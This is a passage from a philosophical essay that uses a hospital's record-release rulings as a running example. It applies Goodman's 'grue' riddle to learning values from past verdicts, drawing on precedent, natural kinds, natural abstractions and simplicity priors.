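This ruling eliminates only the parent's agreement. A learner with no earlier experience raises its probability for each of the other three rules from 25% to 33%. The experienced learner is in a much better position. Suppose it began by treating every possible split of areas between agreement and paperwork as equally likely. After seeing 18 out of 18 areas go by agreement, it gives a probability of 19/20, or 95%, that the next one will too, by Laplace's rule of succession. Before the ruling, it divides that 95% equally between the teenager's agreement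 and the parent's, and the other 5% equally between the form and the stamp.

| Rule for the new area | No experience: before ruling | No experience: after | 18 earlier areas: before ruling | 18 earlier areas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's agreement | 25% | 33% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Parent's agreement | 25% | 0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Signed form | 25% | 33% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Official stamp | 25% | 33% | 2.5% | 5% |

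A second request arrives with the form and stamp in order, but this teenager hasn't agreed. The inexperienced learner gives a 67% chance that release is right, and the experienced one about 10%. The experienced learner had already learned from the 18 earlier areas to look for agreement, and it learned whose agreement counts from the one ruling on counselling notes.

If agreement and paperwork had always gone together in the earlier areas, as they did in the clinic's 1,000 rulings, the experienced learner would still be at 50–50 between the two kinds of feature. Kemp and colleagues found a related result about how to spread a fixed number of observations. With 64 marbles to draw from uniform bags, their model learned most about bags in general from two marbles out of each of 32 bags. From 32 marbles out of each of two bags, it learned a lot about those two bags and little about others. From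 one marble out of each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about uniformity. This suggests collecting verdicts on a few revealing cases from many areas of life, rather than on many unrevealing cases from a single area, as in the clinic's rulings.

Children seem to learn in a similar way. In an experiment that the same paper discusses, researchers spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of four invented kinds of object, with two examples of each. The two examples always matched in shape but differed in size, texture and colour. Afterwards the children also extended a new name by shape, picking the shape match out of three objects 70% of the time, at an age when children don't normally do so. But children who had the same training without the names didn't generalize by shape to new kinds, although the model predicts that they should have. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children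 may not have realized that the paired objects belonged together. A learner of verdicts also needs to know which rulings belong to the same area of decision, or it can't learn how the areas differ.

The model also faces Goodman's riddle at the level of overhypotheses. "Agreement decides in every area that the hospital opens before 2027, and paperwork decides in later ones" fits the 18 areas perfectly. My imagined learner ignored this overhypothesis only because its designer left it out. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the top-level assumptions, and they hope these can be simple enough that nobody objects to them.

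A simple assumption can still be wrong about a particular area. Many countries require doctors to report certain infectious diseases whether or not the patient agrees or fills in a form. A learner that considers only the four rules above would give the true rule a probability of zero, and its experience of 18 other areas would make it confident in the wrong answer.

### Precedent

Judges have faced a version of this problem for centuries. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares legal precedent to AI training data: a judge looks for the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to the case at hand. For readers who find that picture too simple, Caputo points to "Precedent", a 1987 article by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer.

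Whether a past case binds a later one depends on how we describe the past case. In one of the clinic's rulings, an adult patient freely agreed and signed a form, and the staff released the scans to a surgeon. We can truthfully describe this ruling as "a patient agreed, and the staff released the records", which has no bearing on the sedated patient, or as "a signed form was on file, and the staff released the records", which covers her case exactly.

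The maxim that we should treat like cases alike doesn't help, because it leaves open which likenesses matter. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls it close to an empty tautology unless someone adds a substantive criterion of likeness. The legal scholar Sinclair adds that any two cases are alike in some respect, and that dismissing a difference as trivial assumes what is in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* begins its list of philosophical problems about precedent with the question of when two cases count as the same.

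In practice, courts rely heavily on entrenched categories. Lawyers describe cases in terms of "negligence", "contract" and "consent" because earlier courts did so, and an advocate who proposed "agreeform" would fail. Each decision that uses one of these categories entrenches it a little more. Caputo says that when several extensions fit the precedents equally well, the judge chooses between them by reference to justice, equity, policy or principle. This resolves the deadlock between A and S, but it requires the same kind of judgment that the learner was supposed to acquire from the record.

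In *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, Schauer (2007) stresses that a precedent binds even a judge who thinks it was wrong. A court may have good reasons for this, such as letting people plan their lives around settled law. But a learner trying to work out what is good has no such reason. For that purpose, a past verdict is evidence, and a mistaken verdict is bad evidence however long it has stood.

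### Unjust categories

For centuries English courts held that a married woman generally could not make contracts or own most kinds of property in her own name. "Married woman" was a thoroughly entrenched legal category. A learner trained on verdicts up to 1860 would have extended the restriction to railway shares and other new cases, and Goodman's test would have supported the extension. Goodman held that well-entrenched predicates are the right ones because they are entrenched, which seems to endorse any injustice that has lasted long enough.

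The extension accurately predicted what judges in 1861 would approve, but it was a terrible guide to what was right. The objection to entrenchment as a test is therefore weak if the learner is trying to predict recorded approval or approval if asked, but strong if it is trying to predict goodness.

Goodman's best reply comes from a more general view of justification. In a passage that Speaks quotes, Goodman says that rules and particular inferences justify each other when we bring them into agreement. We may change a rule that leads to a result we can't accept, or reject a result that breaks a rule we refuse to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* credits Goodman with describing this technique before it was called reflective equilibrium. On this view, entrenchment is where we start, and the people who changed the law on married women's property were using the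 method correctly.

I think this is a good defence of Goodman, but it doesn't carry over to a learner that must fit its record. A reformer in 1860 might have proposed that any adult of sound mind can make contracts. Thousands of court rulings had contradicted that hypothesis, so the theory of entrenchment would have excluded it from consideration. Reformers could say that the old rulings were wrong, but the learner can treat them as wrong only if its designers allow for mistaken verdicts, including ones that all err in the same direction, and something outside the record indicates which verdicts are mistaken.

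Moral categories are also under less outside pressure than colour words. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, notes that Goodman's theory has a relativist consequence, since it makes whether an inference is proper depend on the language in which someone makes it. Hatef adds that language has developed under pressure from the world and bears traces of it. A community that sorted mushrooms badly would soon find out, whereas one that denied married women their property could go on doing so for generations without any of its predictions failing.

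So entrenchment is useful for ruling out rules like G, which nobody has ever used, but it offers almost no protection against unjust rules, because people have often used them.

### New moral concepts

In 1957 a California appeals court used the phrase "informed consent" in a case about a patient who had not heard about the risks of a procedure. The phrase had almost no history in law, while doctors had long treated a patient's yes as consent. If we judge the new predicate only by its own history, we extend the older one instead and conclude that a patient who agreed without knowing the risks has consented.

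When the term "informed consent" was new, it could already inherit entrenchment from an older idea. Courts had refused for centuries to hold people to bargains they had made because of a lie, so the principle that agreement needs some knowledge of the facts was well entrenched.

However, a new concept may have several possible parents. Activists in the United States began to use the term "sexual harassment" in the mid-1970s. Several federal trial courts at first dismissed women's claims, reasoning that a supervisor's advances were a personal matter unrelated to employment law. By 1977 appeals courts were treating such conduct as sex discrimination, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1986. "Personal matter" and "discrimination" were both established categories, and the verdict depended on which one the new concept belonged to. In 1975, a learner relying on entrenchment would have faced another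 deadlock or, worse, followed the older and more common category with some confidence.

### Word counts and practice

A language model learns mostly from text, and the frequency of a word in text is a poor measure of entrenchment in Goodman's sense. "Grue" appears many thousands of times in philosophical writing, nearly always as an example of a predicate that we should *not* project. A clerk who checks for a signature and hands over a file, on the other hand, makes a projection without writing anything down. A model that preferred rules with common words in them would favor features that people often write about, such as forms in administrative text.

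One reply is that text contains much more than word counts. People write down their inferences and reasons ("we released it because she agreed"), and they argue about which reasons are good. To predict such text well, a model has to learn how people use a term as well as how often, so it would also learn that philosophers mention "grue" without relying on it. This seems right, but the model would be learning from people who explain themselves in writing, and their practice may not be typical.

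Goodman defines entrenchment as a property of the class a word refers to, not of the word itself. We can therefore test whether a learner has acquired the practice by replacing "agreement" with a rare synonym, or with a made-up word that we have clearly defined. Its verdicts should stay the same. If its verdict on the sedated patient changes with the wording, it has learned something about the words that Goodman's theory gives it no reason to use.

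## Natural kinds and whether values mark any

Entrenchment depends on which predicates people happen to have relied on. Many philosophers have wanted an answer to Goodman that depends more on the things being classified, such as emeralds. They hold that some groupings, called *natural kinds*, reflect structure in the world. Members of a natural kind share further properties, so we can safely project the kind to new cases. Gold is a standard example. All pure samples melt at the same temperature, conduct electricity and resist rust, so a chemist who tests one sample learns about the rest.

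Most groupings offer nothing like this. Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds* cites John Stuart Mill's example of Linnaeus, the botanist who classified plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. Plants with the same number usually have little else in common. Scientists also revise their lists of kinds. They regarded "phlogisticated air" as a kind until after Lavoisier's chemical revolution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*.

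If "freely agreed" marked a natural kind and "agreeform" didn't, the clinic's learner would have a reason to prefer Rule A to Rule G that didn't depend on anyone's habits of speech. Whether "freely agreed" marks a natural kind depends on what makes a kind natural.

### Quine on the sense of similarity

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argues that an animal must find some things more alike than others before it has learned anything. Otherwise every new stimulus would resemble the old one equally, and the animal could never form a habit. For example, an animal that has earned food by responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Quine thought that people too are born with standards of similarity.

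On this account, inborn standards of similarity fit the world as well as they do because of natural selection. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Quine calls the sense of similarity an animal endowment and presumes that selection produced it insofar as it gives us reasonable success in simple inductions. For example, animals that grouped poisonous berries with safe ones left fewer descendants.

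We project "green" because noticing colours served our ancestors well, and we don't project "grue" because no animal finds early green things similar to late blue ones. This explains our habit without justifying it. Imagine an ancestor whose inborn standards were due to switch from green to blue in 2036. It would have picked the same berries as its neighbours and left as many descendants, so selection could not have favoured either. A brain that keeps track of the date would need extra machinery, which may be why no such animal evolved, but this doesn't show that emeralds will stay green. Quine accepted this limitation. He aimed to use science to explain why induction has worked, not to defend science against someone who doubts all of it.

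Inborn standards can also mislead. Khalidi quotes Quine's remark that "color is king in our innate quality space" but is "undistinguished in cosmic circles". As a science matures, it replaces these standards with its own. Chemists compare substances by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by their ancestry or genes.

Quine's account gives "freely agreed" only weak support. People probably have some inborn sensitivity to whether others are willing, since an unwilling partner may resist, retaliate or leave. But natural selection would favour noticing the wishes of people who can respond in these ways, and a sedated patient can't. Our sense of which cases are alike might therefore be least reliable in the case the clinic has to decide. No mature science of consent has corrected that sense, as chemistry corrected our reliance on colour.

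### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis argues that the difference between "green" and "grue" lies in the properties themselves. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous. Any two objects then share infinitely many properties, whether they are duplicates or completely different, so sharing a property doesn't show that they resemble each other. Only a small minority of properties are *natural*. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties affect what things cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Unit electric charge is perfectly natural, being metallic is less natural, and being grue is much less natural still. Lewis can therefore accept Goodman's point that the definitions of "green" and "grue" are symmetrical and still hold that green is the more natural property.

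Lewis used naturalness to explain how words and thoughts can be about one thing and not another, and one of these arguments comes very close to the problem of value learning. Suppose we want to work out what a clerk believes and values from everything the clerk does. The clerk clearly wants the patients in view to be well. An interpretation of the clerk assigns each possible world a probability and a desirability. Now take two worlds that are alike in everything the clerk will ever see or do, and differ only in how patients elsewhere are faring:

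| | Reasonable interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen patients are well | probability 30%, value 10 | probability 10%, value 0 |
| Unseen patients suffer | probability 10%, value 0 | probability 30%, value 10 |

In both columns the two worlds have a total probability of 40% and a probability-weighted average value of 7.5. The clerk's choices depend only on these totals and averages, because no choice or piece of evidence separates the two worlds. Both interpretations therefore predict the same behaviour on every occasion. Watching the clerk for longer would not rule out the perverse one, in which the clerk thinks that unseen patients are probably suffering and is pleased about it.

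Lewis concludes that interpretation needs a presumption in favour of reasonable attitudes with fairly natural contents. We should credit people with believing that things are green, not grue, and with wanting a long life, not with wanting one unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. The perverse clerk's values, which switch when patients go out of view, are similarly odd. For Lewis, this presumption is part of what it *is* to have a belief or desire with a certain content, rather than a discovery about human psychology that someone could have made by treating all contents as equally eligible.

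This also answers Kripke's sceptic. Adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while "quadding" them is "worse by a disjunction", as Lewis puts it. A person can intend to quadd, but only by saying or thinking something that favours it. Otherwise, they intend to add. Similarly, the clinic's staff were following Rule A, not Rule G, because nothing they said or did favoured the switch at New Year.

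It is less clear that they were following A rather than S, the rule that goes by the signed form. Having a signed form on file looks at least as natural a property as having freely agreed, which depends on what the person understood, wanted and feared. Lewis allows other evidence to outweigh naturalness, such as the staff's reasons for introducing forms, but the 1,000 rulings don't include those reasons.

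Using naturalness as a test would also require a way to measure it. If we measure it by distance from fundamental physics, consent, money and promises all rank low, yet people refer to them without difficulty. Robert Williams, in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015), thinks Lewis's own use of naturalness has implausible commitments, and considers several ways to modify it.

### Boyd on clusters and mechanisms

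An account designed for biology and the social sciences is more promising for "freely agreed". *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) argues that many kinds have no single defining feature. Their members share most of a family of properties, which occur together because some make the others more likely or because an underlying process maintains them all. Boyd calls this *homeostasis*, the word for how a body keeps its temperature steady.

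Species are the leading example. Tigers resemble one another imperfectly, and interbreeding maintains the features they share, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Boyd's other example is health. Medical research can settle some hard questions about which of two people is healthier, occasionally with a surprising answer, but other comparisons have no answer. Boyd thinks a sharper definition wouldn't help, because it would force doctors either to draw distinctions that explain nothing or to ignore similarities that matter.

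The underlying process explains why projection works. If an animal has several of the features in a cluster, the process that produces them is probably present, and we can expect the rest. No such process unites grue things, or green things in general, since frogs, emeralds and traffic lights have little in common besides their colour. But the green of emeralds comes from traces of chromium or vanadium, which don't depend on the year or on whether a jeweller has examined the stone. Boyd's account therefore supports projecting "green" from some emeralds to others without treating green things as a kind.

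"Freely agreed" could be a modest cluster of this sort. People who understand a request and can refuse it without penalty also tend to stand by their decision, cooperate afterwards and not feel wronged. The cluster would probably have borderline cases, such as a patient who agrees because her employer expects it, and some of these may have no correct answer.

A process also kept agreement and signed forms together at the clinic. Suppose the staff always explained the release and then handed a pen to someone alert enough to refuse. Sedation interrupts that process. A learner that understood the process, rather than only the correlation, could predict that a signed form would stop being a sign of agreement. But it couldn't work out from the process whether the earlier releases were right because of the agreement or because of the form.

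Khalidi thinks Boyd's account of natural kinds is too strict, and would keep the requirement that causes connect a kind's properties but drop the requirement of homeostasis. For example, a larva's skill at finding food helps it become an adult, whose success in reproducing produces more such larvae. These properties cause one another across generations without a central mechanism. Species also change over time, so no fixed balance needs to hold them together. Dropping homeostasis makes it easier for social categories to qualify as natural kinds, provided they support real generalizations.

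### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

Boyd mainly wanted to argue that goodness itself could be such a kind. People have important needs, some physical and some psychological or social. Boyd's tentative list includes love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, intellectual and artistic expression, and recreation. The goods that satisfy these needs tend to support one another when people have them in moderation. Friends help us through illness, for instance, and good health makes it easier to keep up with friends. Social arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education also help these goods occur together.

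On this proposal, moral goodness is the cluster of goods together with whatever unifies it. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens what keeps them together. Boyd compares this with designing a car, where economy, performance and comfort can conflict but a good engineer finds ways to improve them together. We learn about goodness by observation, including from large social experiments. People could not understand what democracy contributes to human life until someone had tried it, and Boyd thinks these early experiments also made it easier to see that slavery was wrong.

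Boyd calls the proposal a controversial and optimistic empirical hypothesis, and he aims to show only that it is plausible. He says little directly about wrongness, because he treats obligation and justice as derived from the good and leaves out the derivation.

If Boyd is right, goodness is projectible much as health is. A learner that saw a policy improve people's friendships and their control over their lives could reasonably expect it to bring other benefits. The clinic's Rule A would also have some independent support, since control over one's life is on the list.

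One difficulty is that bad things cluster too. In a caste society, rules about marriage, work, schooling and worship can reinforce one another for centuries. So stability can't be what makes a cluster good, and Boyd relies on human needs to distinguish good clusters from bad ones. But some people may have a real psychological need to dominate others. Boyd could rightly answer that satisfying this need damages everyone else's goods. That damage is decisive, though, only if everyone's needs matter, and it isn't obvious that psychology could establish that they do.

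The cluster also gives least guidance when the goods in it conflict. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would save her life. Health favours treating her, and control over her own life favours respecting the refusal. Past cases in which these goods went together don't show how to weigh them here. Boyd thinks we should preserve the balance among the goods, and he accepts that some moral questions have no determinate answer. A learner that must always output "approve" or "disapprove" would hide this indeterminacy.

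### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd's argument also needs the word "good" to refer to this cluster. People talked about water for centuries before anyone knew it was H₂O, and they could do so because water itself influenced how they used the word. Boyd's general theory is that a term refers to a kind if causal links between them tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. People could then refer to goodness while being badly mistaken about it.

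Hilary Putnam tested ideas about "water" with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its lakes. A Twin Earther who says "water is not H₂O" isn't contradicting us, because the word refers to XYZ there. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons told a similar story about morality, which *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* sets out. On Earth, a consequentialist property such as maximizing net happiness regulates the use of "good". On Moral Twin Earth, people apply "good" to options that they can will as a universal law, and they resent those who choose otherwise. The word guides deliberation and feeling in the same way on both planets.

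Suppose that an Earthling calls it good to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earther denies it. If different properties regulate their uses of "good", then on a causal theory the two words refer to different things, and the speakers disagree no more than two people talking about H₂O and XYZ. Horgan and Timmons find this unbelievable, because the two seem to disagree about what is good. They conclude that "good" doesn't get its reference in the way "water" does.

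One reply is that the story rests on a misreading of Boyd. Väyrynen (2018) argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable, because on that theory a word refers to a property only if using the word gives people significant access to truths about that property. It isn't enough that the property currently prompts them to use the word. We would therefore need to know where each community's moral inquiry is heading before concluding that they refer to different things, and the story doesn't include that information.

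In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), David Merli also argues that the story is underdescribed and loses its intuitive force once the details are filled in. Merli adds that if we take its stipulations seriously, we have reason to revise our first reaction. Merli further suggests treating the final "ought" before action as expressing a commitment, so that the two speakers can conflict over what to do even if their moral words refer to different things.

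Lewis's theory suggests another way out, which several philosophers have developed. If moral wrongness is much more natural than its rivals, it could be a *reference magnet*, a property so easy to refer to that both communities' words refer to it despite their different habits. They would then disagree about one property, and at least one of them would be wrong about it. But physics gives us no reason to think wrongness is that natural. "Increases total pleasure" might even be more natural by that standard, and then our words would refer to pleasure whether or not pleasure is all that matters. Supporters need a kind of naturalness that doesn't come from physics and a reason to think wrongness has it.

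*Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) gives a different explanation of why "wrong" keeps its reference. It combines the principle that a correct interpretation of people makes their attitudes substantively reasonable with assumptions about what is in fact reasonable. If it is reasonable to avoid and resent wrong acts in particular, we have grounds to interpret a word as referring to wrongness when people avoid and resent the acts they apply it to. But we have to make some moral assumptions before we can begin interpreting.

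For value learning, the dispute affects what different people's verdicts are evidence of. If two communities are talking about the same property, a designer can pool their records and treat some of the disagreements as errors. If they aren't, an average of their verdicts may not describe anything either community cares about. A theory of reference would not settle which norms to act on. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts that both communities could be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, even if they don't disagree. Even if each knew its own norms perfectly, that question would still be open.

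### Whether moral judgment is a kind

People's judgments can follow a pattern even when the things they judge don't form a natural kind. There were no witches in seventeenth-century Europe, but accusations of witchcraft fell disproportionately on older women and often followed quarrels between neighbours. Someone who knew this could have predicted accusations better than chance. Approvals might likewise be predictable even if goodness is not a natural kind.

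The philosopher Victor Kumar argued in "Moral Judgment as a Natural Kind" (2015) that moral judgment is a cluster in Boyd's sense. People tend to treat moral violations as serious, objectively wrong, wrong in other places too, and wrong even if an authority permits them. Kumar draws on experiments that the psychologist Elliot Turiel and others began in the 1970s. Young children typically say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but talking out of turn would be fine with permission.

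Later results were more mixed. In 2007 Daniel Kelly and colleagues asked adults about harmful acts in unfamiliar settings, such as an officer whipping a drunken sailor. Far more people accepted the whipping when the story took place 300 years ago than when it was recent, so they didn't treat the rule against it as universal. Kumar can fairly reply that a cluster allows for exceptions, but the claim becomes empty if the features occur separately often enough.

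In "The Disunity of Morality and Why It Matters to Philosophy" (2012), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley looked for something that unifies moral judgments, in their content, in how they feel or in the brain, and found nothing that all and only moral judgments share. A 2011 brain-imaging study they did with Carolyn Parkinson compared judgments about harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust, and found that each type activated largely different brain networks. Only one region, in the medial prefrontal cortex, responded to wrong acts of all three types, and it also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that people judged *not* to be wrong.

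Psychologists distinguish memory for events from memory for skills because brain damage can destroy one and spare the other, and they can still make good predictions about each. If moral judgment is divided in the same way, a learner shouldn't expect to learn much about verdicts on dishonesty from verdicts on harm, but it might still predict each type well from past verdicts of the same type.

Unity wouldn't guarantee predictability, either. Belief is a respectable psychological kind, but knowing what a belief is doesn't tell us what someone believes about the weather. Kumar's four features describe how people hold a moral judgment once they have made it, but to predict a verdict on the sedated patient, a learner needs to know what leads people to their judgments.

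### Natural abstractions

The approaches so far concern which groupings are natural for people or for the world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that the answers will largely coincide for any capable learner. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most details of a system have no effect on things far away, and a small summary captures the information that matters there. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but temperature and pressure are enough for most predictions about its effects on other things. Wentworth expects different learners in the same world to arrive at the same summaries, whether they are people, AI systems or aliens.

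Wentworth and David Lorell gave this idea a mathematical form, which Goodman's bags of marbles can illustrate. Suppose that every bag is uniform in colour, and call the colour of a bag Λ. Two facts make Λ a good summary of the bag:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, one marble tells us nothing more about another.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from either of two marbles alone.

Suppose that a second learner describes bags with a different variable, M, which also mediates between the two marbles, meaning that the marbles are independent given M. Then M must determine Λ. Each marble fixes Λ, so if Λ could still vary once M was known, the two marbles would vary together, which contradicts their independence. So however strange the second learner's concepts are, they must include the information about the bag's colour. Wentworth and Lorell show that similar results hold approximately when the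 two conditions hold approximately.

The theorem doesn't rule out "grue", however. In their 2025 paper on latent variables that stay stable across different ways of describing the world, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two learners already make the same predictions about what they can observe. A learner that expects blue emeralds after 2036 makes different predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem shows that learners who agree about the data must share certain information, but the hypothesis also requires that they come to agree about the data.

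Experiments give some support to that part. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT compared models trained on images with models trained on text. They checked whether pictures that an image model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. More capable language models matched the image models better, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether this reflects strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate between the internal codes of different text models without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the codes had no common structure.

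People wrote the text and chose what to photograph, so these models may agree partly because they all learned from material that people had already sorted. Neither study focused on value concepts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, accepts part of the hypothesis. In 2024 he expected an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well for things like electrons, less well for the actions available to it, and worst where a concept depends on the mind that uses it. For example, whether people find an explanation easy to understand depends on how their minds work, and an AI might have no similar notion of effort. Yudkowsky thinks human values are full of such concepts. Wanting to be happy and wanting control over our own future, for instance, both refer back to the person who has them.

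Wentworth replied about a year and a half later that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do when thinking about its own work, but might still need the concept to predict people. Likewise, people talk about their values, argue over them and sometimes act on them, so representing those values would help a system predict people. But representing them wouldn't make the system care about them. A learner could use "freely agreed" to predict which patients will complain and still release records based on the form.

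The clinic's concept depends on a mind in two ways. What the patient understood and wanted are facts about her, and a learner can investigate them like any other facts. But "freely agreed" also requires a judgment about how much pressure is too much. A tired nurse who sighs at a patient's questions puts some pressure on her, and so does a relative who threatens to stop visiting. Where the line falls depends partly on what the people who use the phrase care about, so the category is value-dependent. A learner could measure every kind of pressure accurately and still have no reason of its own to draw the line where they do.

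## Simplicity as a test of which rule to extend

Most people who encounter Rule G object that it is needlessly complicated. Rule A mentions only the patient's free agreement, whereas G mentions the agreement, the form, a date and an instruction to switch. A preference for simpler rules, known as Occam's razor, would favor A over G without relying on a history of use or a theory of natural kinds. But applying this preference requires a way to measure simplicity.

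### Description length

The usual measure is *description length*, the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the shortest statement of a rule in some fixed language. Suppose the clinic's language has 16 symbols: the ten digits, "agreed", "form", "and", "if before", "otherwise" and "stop". Four bits are enough to pick out one symbol, so the rules have these lengths:

| Rule | Shortest statement | Length |
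|---|---|---|
| A | agreed, stop | 8 bits |
| S | form, stop | 8 bits |
| G | if before, 2, 0, 2, 7, agreed, otherwise, form, stop | 36 bits |

A *simplicity prior* gives a rule K bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, which is the chance of spelling out the rule by tossing a coin once for each bit. Every statement of a rule ends in "stop", so no complete statement is the beginning of another, and the weights therefore add up to at most 1. G is 28 bits longer than A, so A is initially 2²⁸ = 268,435,456 times more probable. Both rules fit the clinic's 1,000 rulings perfectly, so the rulings don't change these odds.

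The prior also weakens Arvan's argument that there is a badly behaved rule for every possible date. The language can express 10,000 versions of G, one for each four-digit year, and all of them fit the record. But A outweighs all 10,000 combined by about 27,000 to one.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every pattern that a computer can generate. The language is then a universal programming language, which can express any program. A string's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the idea's appeal with two small Python programs. The one that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while the one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever takes six. After ten zeros, a learner that favours short programs should therefore expect another zero, much as we expect another green emerald.

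### Changing the language

The two rules swap lengths if we replace "agreed" and "form" in the clinic's language with "agreeform" and "formagree", the terms we defined earlier by swapping agreement and form at New Year. G then takes 8 bits and A takes 36, so the odds are 268 million to one in favour of G. Neth makes the same point about programming languages. In a "gruesome" language, a sequence of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a sequence of only zeros, and the theory gives no reason to prefer a natural language to a gruesome one.

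Defenders of the approach usually answer with the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages P and Q, there is a constant c such that, for every string x:

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c

Here K_P(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in P. The theorem holds because an interpreter written in P can run any program in Q. Putting the interpreter in front of a Q program turns it into a P program, so the shortest P program for x is longer than the shortest Q program by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with P and Q swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

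But a small constant can change the odds enormously. If a change of language lengthens A by 20 bits and leaves G alone, the odds move by a factor of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Twenty bits is less than three typed characters, and real interpreters are far longer. We also have to choose the two languages before the theorem gives us a constant. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that, for a single given string, the difference between two languages "can be literally anything".

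Another defence is that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives one version of this argument, in which the number of wrong predictions depends on the complexity of the true pattern, and a new language changes that complexity by at most a constant. To see why in the clinic's case, suppose the learner always predicts the verdict with more total weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, the correct verdict eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The weights start at a total of 1 or less, so after m mistakes at most 2⁻ᵐ remains. If A is the right rule, its weight of 2⁻ᴷ always survives, so m can't exceed K. The learner therefore makes at most 8 mistakes in the ordinary language and at most 36 in the gruesome one.

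This guarantee depends on someone correcting every mistake, and all 36 mistakes could come after New Year, each one a wrongful release of somebody's records. The guarantee also has little to do with simplicity, because the calculation works however the weight is shared out, as long as the true rule gets some. Sterkenburg draws a similar conclusion about Solomonoff's method, which is reliable in the long run because it gives every computable possibility some weight. It isn't clear what favouring short descriptions adds.

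Neth finds a further problem for any learner that can be built. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so such a learner has to approximate it, and two different approximations may disagree forever.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the new data, since the choice of language matters less for long strings. This is a good reply for emeralds, because the knowledge would include the chemistry of green stones. It is weaker for consent, because science covers what sedation does to a patient's understanding but not whether it is wrong to release her records without that understanding. Even for emeralds there is no guarantee, since *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves that for any finite amount of data, some choice of language can overwhelm it.

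### Aaronson on complexity

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson offers a justification of Occam's razor that depends less on vocabulary. It comes from a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose a learner considers N rules, one of them is right, and cases arrive independently from a fixed source. Valiant's theory says how many cases are enough:

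m = (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

Given enough past cases from a source, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every rule the learner allows that fits them all will also be right about at least a fraction 1 − ε of future cases from that source. Allowing only short rules reduces the number of cases needed, because there are fewer short rules. At most 256 rules can be stated in 8 bits or fewer, so with ε and δ both at 1%, about 1,000 cases are enough. If the learner allows rules of up to 36 bits, it needs about 3,000.

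But G passes this test as easily as A does. The guarantee covers only future cases from the same source as the record, where agreement and form always occur together. Aaronson regards this restriction as the theory's most serious drawback, because it leaves out predictions about things unlike anything yet observed. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the sedated patient, whose case is unlike any in the record.

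Aaronson also discusses "grue", which he calls a "small-n effect", where n is the size of the learning problem. People who start with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" once and then refer back to the definition. The definition adds a fixed length to their descriptions, so its share of the total length shrinks as the problem grows.

This is right about lengths, but the odds depend on the difference between two lengths, not their ratio. If two rulebooks of a million bits differ by 28 bits, the simplicity prior still favours the shorter by 268 million to one. Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the riddle. On this view, why "green" fits the way the world works and "grue" doesn't is a question about the world, and we shouldn't expect an analysis of language to settle it.

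### Scorzato on measurement

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, begins by noting that any theory can be written as simply as "Ξ = 0" if we combine all its equations into a single new quantity, Ξ. Scorzato answers that although we can name quantities as we like, we can't choose which ones we are able to measure directly.

A direct measurement gives a value with a continuous margin of error. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1°C, but a single reading never means "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". If a jeweller first examines a green emerald within a second of Goodman's moment t, using a clock that may be a few seconds out, the result in ordinary terms is one small region of possible shades and times. In the grue vocabulary, that region splits in two, because the stone is grue if the jeweller examined it just before t and bleen if just after. So people can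 measure grue only indirectly, with a colour meter and a clock.

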